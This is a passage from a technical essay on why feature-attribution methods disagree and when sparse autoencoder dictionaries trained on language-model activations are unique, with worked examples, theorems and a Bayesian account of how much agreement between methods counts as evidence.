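| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The interaction equals $(x_1 - x_1')(x_2 - x_2')$, so it shrinks from 3 to 1 when the baseline moves closer to the input. The size of an interaction therefore depends on the baseline too, not just on the model.

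Several methods now fit one formula,

$$\phi_i = h_i + \sum_{u \ni i,\ |u| \ge 2} c_u\, h_u,$$

and differ only in the share $c_u$:

- Partial dependence, which sets all the other input features to the baseline, has $c_u = 0$. It ignores interactions and gives $(3, 0)$ with the zero baseline.
- The Shapley value has $c_u = 1/|u|$. It splits each interaction equally and gives $(4.5, 1.5)$.
- Occlusion has $c_u = 1$. It gives the whole interaction to every participant, so the scores $(6, 3)$ add up to 9.

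Laberge and colleagues derive these rules for averages over many baselines, where a form of permutation importance takes the place of occlusion.

With two input features, none of these rules can change the order, because each adds the same amount to both scores. A third feature can change it. For $x_1 x_2 + x_1 + 2x_3$ at $(3, 1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley value ranks $x_3$ (2) above $x_2$ (1.5), while occlusion ranks $x_2$ (3) above $x_3$ (2).

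Integrated gradients divides an interaction according to its functional form. It splits $x_1 x_2$ evenly, which is why it matched the Shapley value above. For $x_1 x_2^2 + x_1$, it gives two thirds of the interaction to $x_2$ because $x_2$ is squared. The scores at $(3, 1)$ become $(4, 2)$, while the Shapley value still gives $(4.5, 1.5)$.

### When there is nothing to divide

If a function is additive, $f(x) = c + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$, all the interaction terms are zero and only the choice of baseline remains. Occlusion changes only the term $f_i$, so its score is

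$$f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i').$$

Integrated gradients integrates the slope of $f_i$ from $x_i'$ to $x_i$, which by the fundamental theorem of calculus gives the same difference, $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x_i')$. The Shapley value averages the change in output from adding feature $i$ over all orders in which features can be added. That change equals this difference whichever features are already present, so the average does too.

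Gradient methods may not agree with the three methods above. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$ with a zero baseline, those three give 9, the gradient gives 6, and gradient times input gives 18. Laberge and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement requires interactions holds for the methods they compare (partial dependence, Shapley values and permutation importance), and only when all of them use the same reference data.

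Correlated input features can also make attribution methods disagree about an additive model, as Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRANITE*. As in the earlier example of income and loan size, a method can fill in absent features either based on the features that are present or independently of them. In *GRANITE*'s toy example, one feature enters the model as a linear term, but a method that accounts for its correlation with another feature adds a nonlinear term to the first feature's effect.

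As an extreme case, suppose a model computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, both input features average zero in the data, and $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$. At $(3, 3)$, a method that ignores the correlation gives $x_1$ a Shapley value of 3 and $x_2$ a value of zero, which describes what the model computes. A method that respects the correlation gives each feature 1.5, because knowing either feature alone is enough to expect an output of 3. The model never uses $x_2$, but $x_2$ gets half the credit because these values describe what each feature reveals about the output.

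### Agreement without additivity

Laberge and colleagues argue that partial dependence, Shapley values and permutation importance are trustworthy only when they agree, since agreement indicates that there are no interactions. They measure agreement as an average over a dataset, and there the inference is sound under one condition. If the input features are independent, the average squared distance between partial dependence and permutation importance is

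$$\sum_{|u| \ge 2} |u|\, \sigma_u^2,$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the interaction $h_u$. This is zero only if every interaction is zero.

The inference fails for a single prediction, which is all that a rejected loan applicant has. Consider

$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$$

at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ with a zero baseline. This function consists of nothing but interactions, $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_4$. At this input, though, the positive and negative terms cancel for every variable. The gradient, gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME all give zero to all four variables, and so does SmoothGrad on average. Someone who trusted this unanimous result would conclude that none of the variables matters here. But raising $x_1$ and $x_2$ together from 1 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

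### Merging inputs that interact

If interactions between input features cause the disagreement, treating those features as one unit can remove it. In the worked example, merging $x_1$ and $x_2$ into one group leaves no interaction to divide between them, so occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give the group 6 with the zero baseline and 4 with the baseline $(2, 0)$.

Laberge and Ahmad (2026) generalize this in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*. They divide the input features into groups, such as patches of an image, and prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreements among the explanation methods they study, which include occlusion, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. These interactions also cause the conflicts between faithfulness metrics. Without such interactions, a single explanation scores best on all the faithfulness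 metrics they consider.

Grouping also resolves the earlier conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency on $x_1 x_2$. If the two variables form one group, removing the group eliminates the output and keeping it preserves the output, so the explanation passes both tests.

The practical difficulty is finding suitable groups. An unofficial summary, Papernotes' *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, describes a search that starts from single input features or small patches. At each step, the search finds the group whose score changes most when its interactions with other groups are counted, then merges it with the group it interacts with most strongly. For images, it merges only neighbouring patches.

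According to Papernotes, the search recovered groups that the researchers had built into synthetic functions. On a marketing dataset, merging also reduced disagreement between pairs of methods that the search had not used. Neither result is strong evidence that the groups are useful, because the synthetic functions had the structure the search looks for, and putting all the input features into one group would remove every disagreement. A comparison on photographs is more informative. Across three image classifiers, the merged patches produced less disagreement than patches of the same average size from a regular grid or a standard segmentation method.

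Merging features also loses information. A user can't tell from a score of 6 for the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ which of the two to change, and Laberge and Ahmad end their slides by asking how to interpret a group's contribution. Grouping doesn't help with the choice of baseline either, since the pair's score was 6 with one baseline and 4 with the other.

Laberge and Pequignot's earlier remedy divides the data and keeps the input features separate. Their example is a model that returns $x_0$ when $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2$ otherwise. Over all the data, the methods disagreed strongly about the importance of $x_1$. When the researchers split the data at $x_1 = 0.02$ and explained each part separately, the methods agreed, because the model is almost linear within each part. The role of $x_1$ then shows mainly in where the data is split.

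### Explanations as local approximations

Functional decomposition leaves out the gradient methods. Another account, by Han and colleagues, covers these as well. They treat an attribution as the weights of a linear model $g$ that imitates $f$ in some neighbourhood of the input, and show that eight methods fit this description. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use and in how they measure the error:

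| Method | Inputs that $g$ has to imitate | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to nothing | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a LIME variant for continuous inputs | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by factors from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
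| LIME | Masked inputs, mostly those close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Masked inputs with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One input feature at a time | Outputs |

In the worked example, the gradient gives the linear model $6 + 2(x_1 - 3) + 3(x_2 - 1)$. This model predicts 6.50 at the nearby point $(3.1, 1.1)$, where the true value is 6.51, but −3 at $(0, 0)$, where the true value is 0. Dividing the Shapley scores by the inputs gives the linear model $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$, which is exact at $(0, 0)$ but predicts only 6.30 at $(3.1, 1.1)$. Neither method is wrong, since each is accurate in the region it was meant for.

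Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem along these lines. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x),$$

the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs, with $\ell$ as the measure of error. If $f$ is itself linear, this is zero and the theorem has no force. If $f$ is far from linear, no explanation fits everywhere. The theorem doesn't say where the bad neighbourhood lies, however, and its proof builds one around a point chosen to make the explanation fail. A user may have no interest in that region.

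In experiments closer to practice, the researchers explained 100 predictions of a neural network that estimates life expectancy from data on countries, then disturbed the input features that each method ranked lowest. If an explanation is good, disturbing these features should barely change the output. When the researchers set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. They found the same pattern on other networks and on credit data. A faithfulness test therefore tends to favour methods that use the same neighbourhood as the test, which is another reason such tests contradict one another.

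To choose among methods, Han and colleagues suggest requiring, at a minimum, that a method recover a linear model exactly. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass, while the methods that return $w_i x_i$ fail. This is a weak reason to reject the methods that fail. As Han and colleagues note, a small change in the loss makes integrated gradients pass, and the change amounts to leaving out the multiplication by the input. Anyone who wants to know how much an applicant's income contributed to a score, rather than how much each extra dollar would add, needs $w_i x_i$.

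### What a complete and linear attribution cannot establish

Choosing a neighbourhood does not guarantee that a method will answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature gets the score it would get if its own term were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. Occlusion is not complete, and LIME is complete only with the Shapley weighting, as Sarpong and Commey note in their taxonomy.

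A case with one input feature contains the main idea. Completeness forces its score to be $f(x) - f(x')$, so the score depends on the model's output at only two points. Take $x = 3$ and $x' = 0$, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) = x(4 - x).$$

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so every complete method gives $x$ an attribution of 3 in both cases. But at $x = 3$, the first function has slope 1 and the second has slope −2. If $x$ is income and $f$ is a credit score, two applicants could receive identical explanations even though more income would raise one applicant's score and lower the other's.

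Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours a model shows near $x$. Specificity is the user's guaranteed chance of being right when the model shows the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance when it shows the second. For any decision rule based on a complete and linear attribution,

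$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss that ignores the attribution already achieves equality, with 0.5 on each side. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies partly outside the region of interest and that the model class is rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions. Neural networks satisfy this second assumption.

This result limits what agreement can show. In the one-input example there are no interactions, so integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion all give the same score, but that score does not indicate whether $f$ is rising or falling. Grouping input features or dividing the data to remove disagreement would not change that.

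The guarantees describe the worst case over all models in the class, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing an input feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. Shapley values and integrated gradients almost always did about as well as random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images no method did much better than chance.

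These are local questions, so the gradient should have an advantage, and the results do not show that Shapley values fail at dividing up an output. The results matter because people read Shapley values as answers to such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about local explanations in general. A single explanation of one prediction shows nothing definite about a model unless the model is guaranteed to be simple or the explanation is guaranteed to stay stable for nearby inputs. The gradient's better results on tabular data fit this condition, since Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on it were fairly simple.

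### Methods that agree because they are the same calculation

Some methods agree because they are the same calculation under different names. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) shows this for methods that pass scores backwards through a network. One of them, $\epsilon$-LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), starts with the output and divides each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions.

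Suppose a neuron has the value $a_j = \max(0, s_j)$, where $s_j = \sum_i w_{ij} a_i + b_j$, and suppose its score is $a_j c_j$ for some number $c_j$. Input $i$ supplied $w_{ij} a_i$ of the sum $s_j$, so its share is

$$\frac{w_{ij} a_i}{s_j}\, a_j c_j.$$

If the neuron is active, $a_j = s_j$, and the share is $a_i w_{ij} c_j$. If it is inactive, its score is zero. Adding up the shares from all neurons gives $a_i$ times $\sum_j w_{ij} c_j$ over the active ones. This is the chain rule for gradients, so when the scores reach the input they equal gradient times input. (The $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the match is exact as it goes to zero.)

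If a network of this kind has no added constants $b_j$, scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then averages identical gradients, so it too equals gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues show the same for DeepLIFT with a zero baseline.

These four methods can therefore agree exactly while other methods disagree. A small network of this kind can compute $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for positive inputs. At $(2, 3)$, all four give $(0, 3)$, while the Shapley value is $(1, 2)$. The four matching results are not four independent pieces of evidence that $x_1$ deserves no credit, because the methods all amount to the same calculation here. The Shapley value differs because it gives $x_1$ credit for the output it could have produced without $x_2$, which the other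 four methods do not.

A method's name and algorithm don't reliably show which other methods it is equivalent to. SmoothGrad averages gradients and C-LIME fits a regression to the outputs for noisy inputs, but Han and colleagues cite a proof that the two converge to the same scores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the usual axioms, such as completeness and linearity, also tend to make the attributions of any methods that satisfy them similar, though not necessarily identical. Agreement between such methods may therefore come from the axioms rather than the model.

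Whether two methods are equivalent also depends on the network. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) summarizes Ancona's results as showing that DeepLIFT behaves erratically on networks that multiply activations together, while integrated gradients still gives reasonable scores. This may help explain why the two methods agreed closely on short film reviews for a recurrent network but hardly at all for a transformer, since attention multiplies activations. It can't be the whole explanation, because the recurrent network used multiplications too. When two methods are not equivalent, their agreement is not guaranteed in advance.

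### Whether the right question removes the problem

One response is that disagreement among attribution methods was never a problem. Laberge and colleagues say it is expected because the methods describe a model in different ways. Han and colleagues argue that searching for a single best explanation is futile until someone specifies a neighbourhood, which then determines the best method. On this view, users should decide what they want to know and choose a method accordingly.

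The worked example partly supports this. The questions "How much would the output rise per unit of $x_1$?" and "How much would the output fall if $x_1$ were zero?" each have one answer, 2 and 6 respectively. But neither question requires an attribution method, since one can change $x_1$ and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this and calculate how many runs it needs. If a model's output can change by at most one unit per unit of input, about five runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a change of up to 0.05 in one input feature can move the output by 0.01. For ten input features that change together, about 20,000 runs are needed.

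An attribution method needs a rule beyond the model itself to calculate how much of the output of 6 is due to $x_1$, because part of that output exists only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ occur together. The answer can be 3, 4.5 or 6 depending on how the rule treats that part. Examining the model more closely will not settle which rule to use. A user could choose one, such as equal shares, but would have to justify it by its purpose, as with the division of a shared bill.

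In practice, users seldom choose a rule. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Among the respondents, 23.5% said they had not known which method to choose, and 26.5% said it was unclear how to set a method's parameters. The most common reasons for choosing a method were ease of use or good documentation (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%). Moshkovitz and colleagues blame the research field more than the users, because feature-based explanation has no agreed formal definition and methods such as LIME have settings whose meaning nobody has specified. Only 11% of the 617 explainability papers they analysed with a language model contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve.

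Leaving the question unspecified can also benefit the person who chooses the method. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that some researchers value disagreement as a source of diverse views or as a starting point for an audit, but that a dishonest practitioner could pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. In the worked example, a lender could use the zero baseline to avoid mentioning $x_2$, or the baseline $(2, 0)$ to emphasise it, and would report a correctly computed Shapley value either way. Requiring lenders to fix the baseline and the method before they see the results would prevent this, even if nobody can prove that the choice was right.

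## Mathematical conditions for sparse autoencoder runs to agree

A vector of activations can be written as a sum of directions in infinitely many ways, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE), like an attribution method that divides an interaction, needs a rule from outside the model to choose one. The SAE's rule is sparsity. Identifiability is the question of whether that rule leaves only one answer, so that two dictionaries that reconstruct the same data equally well must be the same.

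### Order, scale and sparsity

Let $D$ be the decoder matrix, so that an SAE without biases rebuilds an activation vector as $a = Dz$. Reordering the columns of $D$ is harmless, and so is doubling the length of a column while halving the activation of its latent. Song and colleagues therefore treat two dictionaries as equivalent if

$$D' = D P \Lambda,$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $\Lambda$ multiplies each one by a number other than zero, which may be negative.

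Reconstruction alone cannot narrow the choice this far. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$Dz = (DM)(M^{-1}z),$$

so $DM$ rebuilds the data exactly as well as $D$ does. Sparsity rules out most choices of $M$, because $M^{-1}z$ usually has many more non-zero entries than $z$. A code $z$ is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are non-zero. The mathematical question is when reordering and rescaling are the only changes that keep every code $k$-sparse.

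### The spark condition

Nobody can expect a unique dictionary if the codes are ambiguous even when the dictionary is known. The spark condition excludes this ambiguity. It requires that two different $k$-sparse codes never produce the same activations:

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z'.$$

The difference between two $k$-sparse codes has up to $2k$ non-zero entries. The condition therefore holds exactly when every set of $2k$ columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

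Every set of $2k$ decoder columns can be linearly independent only if the activation vector has at least $2k$ entries. GPT-2's has 768, and an SAE with $k = 64$ needs only 128, so random columns would almost surely satisfy the condition. Learned columns may still violate it. If three of them lie in one plane, the condition fails for any $k$ of 2 or more, because at least one of the three is a weighted sum of the other two.

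### The uniqueness theorem

The theorem that Song and colleagues apply to SAEs comes from earlier work on sparse coding. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that for any dictionary size $m$ and sparsity $k$ there is a set of

$$N = k \binom{m}{k}^2$$

For some sets of $k$-sparse codes, if $D$ satisfies the spark condition and the data consist of $Dz$ for each code $z$ in the set, then any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the data exactly from $k$-sparse codes is equivalent to $D$. Song and colleagues assume the spark condition for both dictionaries, while the original theorem requires it only for $D$.

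The sample is so large because the proof relies on a counting argument. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to choose which $k$ latents are active, and the sample contains $k\binom{m}{k}$ points for each choice. A rival dictionary has to assign each point to one of its own $\binom{m}{k}$ sets of $k$ latents, so at least $k$ points from any single choice must land in the same rival set. Those $k$ points span the same subspace as the $k$ original columns, so the $k$ rival columns span it too.

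Once the subspaces match, their intersections determine the individual columns. For $k = 2$, the plane through columns 1 and 2 meets the plane through columns 1 and 3 only along the line spanned by column 1. The other dictionary contains the same two planes, and Hillar and Sommer show that it must have a column along that line. This step requires each latent to occur in many different combinations. Feature absorption arises in data that lack this variety, for example when "short" never occurs without "starts with S".

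For two TopK SAEs trained on the same data, Song and colleagues give three conditions that together would force the dictionaries to be equivalent:

- Every code is exactly $k$-sparse, which TopK ensures by construction.
- The reconstruction error is zero, on data that include the required sample.
- Encoding completes a round trip: if one builds an activation vector from a $k$-sparse code, the encoder returns that code. This implies the spark condition, because an encoder with one output per input cannot return two different codes for the same activations.

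Real SAEs do not reach zero error. In the main GPT-2 experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, reconstructions missed about 11% of the variance, and two runs could miss different parts. We also cannot check whether the data include the required sample because, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, that depends on the unknown codes behind the data.

The size of the sample is a further obstacle. For 16 latents and $k = 3$, there are 560 combinations, so the formula gives $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ points. Hillar and Sommer also prove smaller bounds for randomly drawn codes:

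| Codes in the sample | Sufficient sample | 16 latents, $k = 3$ | 16,384 latents, $k = 64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed to work for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition | $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ | 940,800 | about $10^{363}$ |
| $k + 1$ random codes for every combination | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | 2,240 | about $10^{182}$ |
| Random combinations, with a 5% chance of failure | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}/0.05$ | 44,800 | about $10^{184}$ |

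Gerasimov and colleagues trained each SAE on about $10^9$ tokens, too few for any of these bounds to guarantee that their runs agree. Under the other assumptions, meeting a bound is sufficient for a unique answer but not necessary, so runs on smaller samples may still agree. Hillar and Sommer don't determine how far the bounds can be lowered, but they cite computer experiments that succeeded with less data. In Song and colleagues' test with 16 planted features and $k = 3$, TopK SAEs nearly recovered the dictionary from 50,000 points. This is about a nineteenth of the 940,800-point bound, though slightly more than the 44,800-point bound for random combinations.

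The theorem also describes only perfect solutions, not the training used to find them. Hillar and Sommer leave noise and convergence to other work. Two runs could therefore disagree even where the answer is unique, if one of them stopped at a poor solution.

### Two dictionaries for one plane

A small example shows how uniqueness can fail. Suppose the activations fill a plane, and an SAE has three latents in that plane, 120 degrees apart:

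$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \quad d_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

Latents in most SAEs cannot take negative values. These three directions divide the plane into three wedges, and any point is a non-negative sum of the two latents at the edges of its wedge. No point needs more than two active latents. Now turn all three by 60 degrees:

$$d_1' = \big(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \quad d_2' = (-1, 0), \quad d_3' = \big(\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

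The rotated dictionary also reconstructs every point in the plane with at most two active latents. The point $(1, 0)$ is $d_1$ in the original dictionary and $d_1' + d_3'$ in the rotated one. But the highest cosine similarity between a vector in one dictionary and a vector in the other is 0.5, so the two share no features at a threshold of 0.7.

If the data are spread evenly in all directions, rotating the whole SAE, including the encoder, leaves its loss unchanged. The random starting weights then determine which orientation training reaches. A real encoder, which applies one linear map and cuts off small values, can only approximate the ideal activations, but it does so equally well at every orientation.

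The dictionary violates the spark condition for $k = 2$ because $d_1 + d_2$ and $-d_3$ are the same point. But the code for $-d_3$ has a negative entry, which an ordinary SAE cannot produce. With an ideal encoder and only non-negative codes, both dictionaries would pass a round-trip test perfectly. Song and colleagues' proof assumes an encoder that can return negative values, so an ordinary SAE that passes the test may still violate the spark condition.

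Negative values also affect how one scores the example. The turned latents are exact opposites of the original ones, for instance $d_2' = -d_1$. PW-MCC uses absolute cosines, so it gives the pair a perfect score, and the theorem counts the two dictionaries as equivalent because it allows negative scaling. For an SAE with non-negative activations they differ, because $d_1$ and $d_2'$ respond to opposite inputs. A turn of 30 degrees gives a different dictionary by either definition:

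| Turn | Highest cosine | Shared features at 0.7 | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 3 of 3 | 0.87 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0 of 3 | 1 |

A turn of sixty degrees is the worst case for the threshold, but a random turn would still produce matches about three quarters of the time. A single plane with three latents is therefore too small to explain features that almost never reappear. Chance matches become rarer as the number of dimensions grows.

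When the data are uneven, one dictionary can have a lower loss than the other, depending on the type of SAE. Suppose most points lie along $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$. For the point $(1, 0)$, the L1 penalty is 1 with the original dictionary and 2 with the turned one, so the original has the lower loss. TopK with $k = 2$ adds no penalty for either. This may help explain why ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and why TopK SAEs were more stable with a smaller $k$. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly suggest that regularisation leaves fewer near-equivalent solutions.

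### Shared subspaces in GPT-2

If unstable features come from free choices of this kind, the individual features should differ between runs, but each run's unstable features should together fill the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the decoder vectors of their 96 GPT-2 runs, where about a tenth of the features were unstable.

They first measured how many dimensions the features fill, using the effective rank,

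$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the matrix of decoder vectors, which measures how far the vectors extend along their $i$-th main axis. A set of vectors that extends equally along $r$ axes has an effective rank of $r$. With equal numbers of features in each group, the effective rank was about 500 of the 768 dimensions (0.65) for unstable features and about 620 (0.81) for stable ones.

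The unstable features therefore fill a smaller region, but it is low-rank only in a relative sense and still has far more than two dimensions. Its size helps the argument in one respect, because two random directions in 500 dimensions rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.15. If each run's latents were random directions within the region, latents from different runs would almost never match at a cosine similarity of 0.7.

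To test whether the region is the same across runs, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors alone. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.73 for features that never reappeared and 0.67 for those that reappeared in at most 10% of runs. Labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. The classifier did almost as well on a run not used in its training. The main axes of the unstable features in one run also captured the unstable features of other runs well. This is weaker evidence when many axes are included, because a random subspace with half the dimensions would capture half the variance.

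Gerasimov and colleagues then built a synthetic dataset to test whether a shared subspace is enough to make features unstable. They planted 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in generic directions and 20 in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs on these points with several seeds. The generic features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the planted ones, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched poorly. They found the same difference with other subspace sizes and sparsity levels.

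Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain a match rate of only one quarter. With four evenly spaced latents, every direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.71. A run with such latents would therefore contain a match for any latent in the plane. The low rate suggests that many learned latents pointed partly out of the plane, or that the runs covered it unevenly. The researchers also found that the learned subspaces were more alike across seeds than random ones but not identical, which is consistent with this.

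A further analysis showed that the data still contained information about the individual planted features. The researchers took points where exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the stable latents' reconstruction, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the planted features than the SAE's own latents were. The clustering worked because each planted feature always had the same strength, so it left a distinct point in the plane, and because the researchers knew how many features to look for. When they put the centres into the decoder and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve. The ambiguity in this model therefore came from the SAE's training objective rather than from a lack of information in the data.

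### Concepts that fill curved regions

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why a language model might contain such shared regions. A latent is a single direction with a variable strength, which suits a concept that varies only in degree. Days of the week and colours do not fit this form. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days form a loop, and those for colours form a curved surface with hue running around it. The paper calls these shapes manifolds. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the shape.

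An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of latents that span its subspace and together reconstruct every point, or it can tile the manifold, with different latents for different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse coder uses a small group if some $k$ dictionary vectors span the manifold's $k$-dimensional subspace, reconstruction error is low, and the overlap between any two dictionary vectors is below $1/(2k-1)$. For a plane the limit is one third, so the three latents at 120 degrees, with an overlap of 0.5, fall outside the theorem. Even where it applies, the theorem does not make the group unique, because another run could span the same plane with two other directions.

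The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama did not find compact groups of latents. Across five SAE types, reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as the researchers added latents, even well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that fired on the same final digit in every decade and others that carried information about the decade. Several latents covered overlapping stretches of the same curve, a pattern the researchers call dilution.

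Bhalla and colleagues argue that different runs could tile the same manifold differently without any of them being wrong. The argument is most convincing for a concept such as temperature, which has no natural boundary where one latent should stop and the next start. Days of the week, by contrast, take seven distinct values, which could lead every run to the same tiles. The main experiments do not compare seeds, so they do not test the argument. One could test it by training several SAEs on Llama and checking whether the latents for years shift along the curve from run to run while together still covering it.

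It is also unclear whether such manifolds explain the unstable features in GPT-2. Bhalla and colleagues mostly studied concepts with a clear meaning, whereas the unstable features mostly concerned spelling. Neither paper shows that the unstable features tile a continuous geometry of spelling, though such a geometry may exist.

### Different directions or missing features

Gerasimov and colleagues show that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, but they acknowledge that they have not shown it produces every unstable feature in a real model. At least two other causes would have similar observable effects.

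Runs might disagree because each learns a different subset of the many rare features. For example, English has far more word fragments than an SAE has spare latents, and if GPT-2 represents them all in one region, the unstable features of every run would come from that region. A larger dictionary should then reduce the share of unstable features, because it has room for more of the rare ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. But it rose slightly at layer 10, and it rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M, so a shortage of latents cannot be the only cause.

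The training signal might also be weak. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable features may lie in directions that have little weight in the squared error. In that case, a unique best dictionary could exist, but finding it would barely reduce the loss.

The example in the plane suggests a way to tell these causes apart. If the second run has only learned other directions, each unstable latent from the first run should be close to a sum of a few latents from the second, as $d_1$ is the sum of $d_1'$ and $d_3'$. If the second run has left the feature out, no such short sum should exist. The sum has to be short to count as evidence, because with 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions almost any vector is a sum of several hundred of them. An auditor who finds no latent for a rare behaviour could use this test to tell whether the SAE has spread the relevant direction over several latents or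 lacks it.

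## How much evidence agreement provides

Agreement supports a claim to the extent that the methods would have been less likely to agree on it if it were false. Suppose a lender asks whether a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial, and gives this claim $H$ a probability of 0.5 before running any method. Two attribution methods each return yes or no, and each is right 80% of the time whether or not $H$ is true. If both return yes, Bayes' theorem gives

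$$P(H \mid \text{yes, yes}) = \frac{P(\text{yes, yes} \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(\text{yes, yes} \mid H)\,P(H) + P(\text{yes, yes} \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)},$$

where $\neg H$ means that $H$ is false. With a prior of 0.5, $P(H)$ and $P(\neg H)$ cancel, so the result depends only on how likely the yes answers are in each case:

| Evidence | Probability if $H$ is true | Probability if $H$ is false | Resulting probability of $H$ |
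|---|---|---|---|
| One method returns yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Two return yes, with independent errors | $0.8^2 = 0.64$ | $0.2^2 = 0.04$ | 0.94 |
| Two return yes, and the second copies the first half the time | $0.5(0.8) + 0.5(0.64) = 0.72$ | $0.5(0.2) + 0.5(0.04) = 0.12$ | 0.86 |
| Two return yes, and the second always copies the first | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

Full copying happens in practice, for example between gradient times input and integrated gradients on the networks where the two are the same calculation.

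A shared artefact does more damage than copying. Suppose that in half of all cases, something common to the methods makes them return yes regardless of the truth, and that otherwise they err independently 20% of the time. If $n$ methods all return yes, the probability of $H$ is

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5(0.8^n)}{\big[0.5 + 0.5(0.8^n)\big] + \big[0.5 + 0.5(0.2^n)\big]}.$$

When one method returns yes, the probability that the claim is true is $0.9/1.5 = 0.60$. When two methods return yes, it is $0.82/1.34 = 0.61$. It falls back to 0.60 with three and to 0.53 with ten. More agreement eventually lowers the probability because ten methods that are each right 80% of the time would rarely all return yes without the artefact, even if the claim were true.

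### Errors that are independent given the truth

The figure of 0.94 requires conditional independence. If $A$ and $B$ are the answers of the two methods, then

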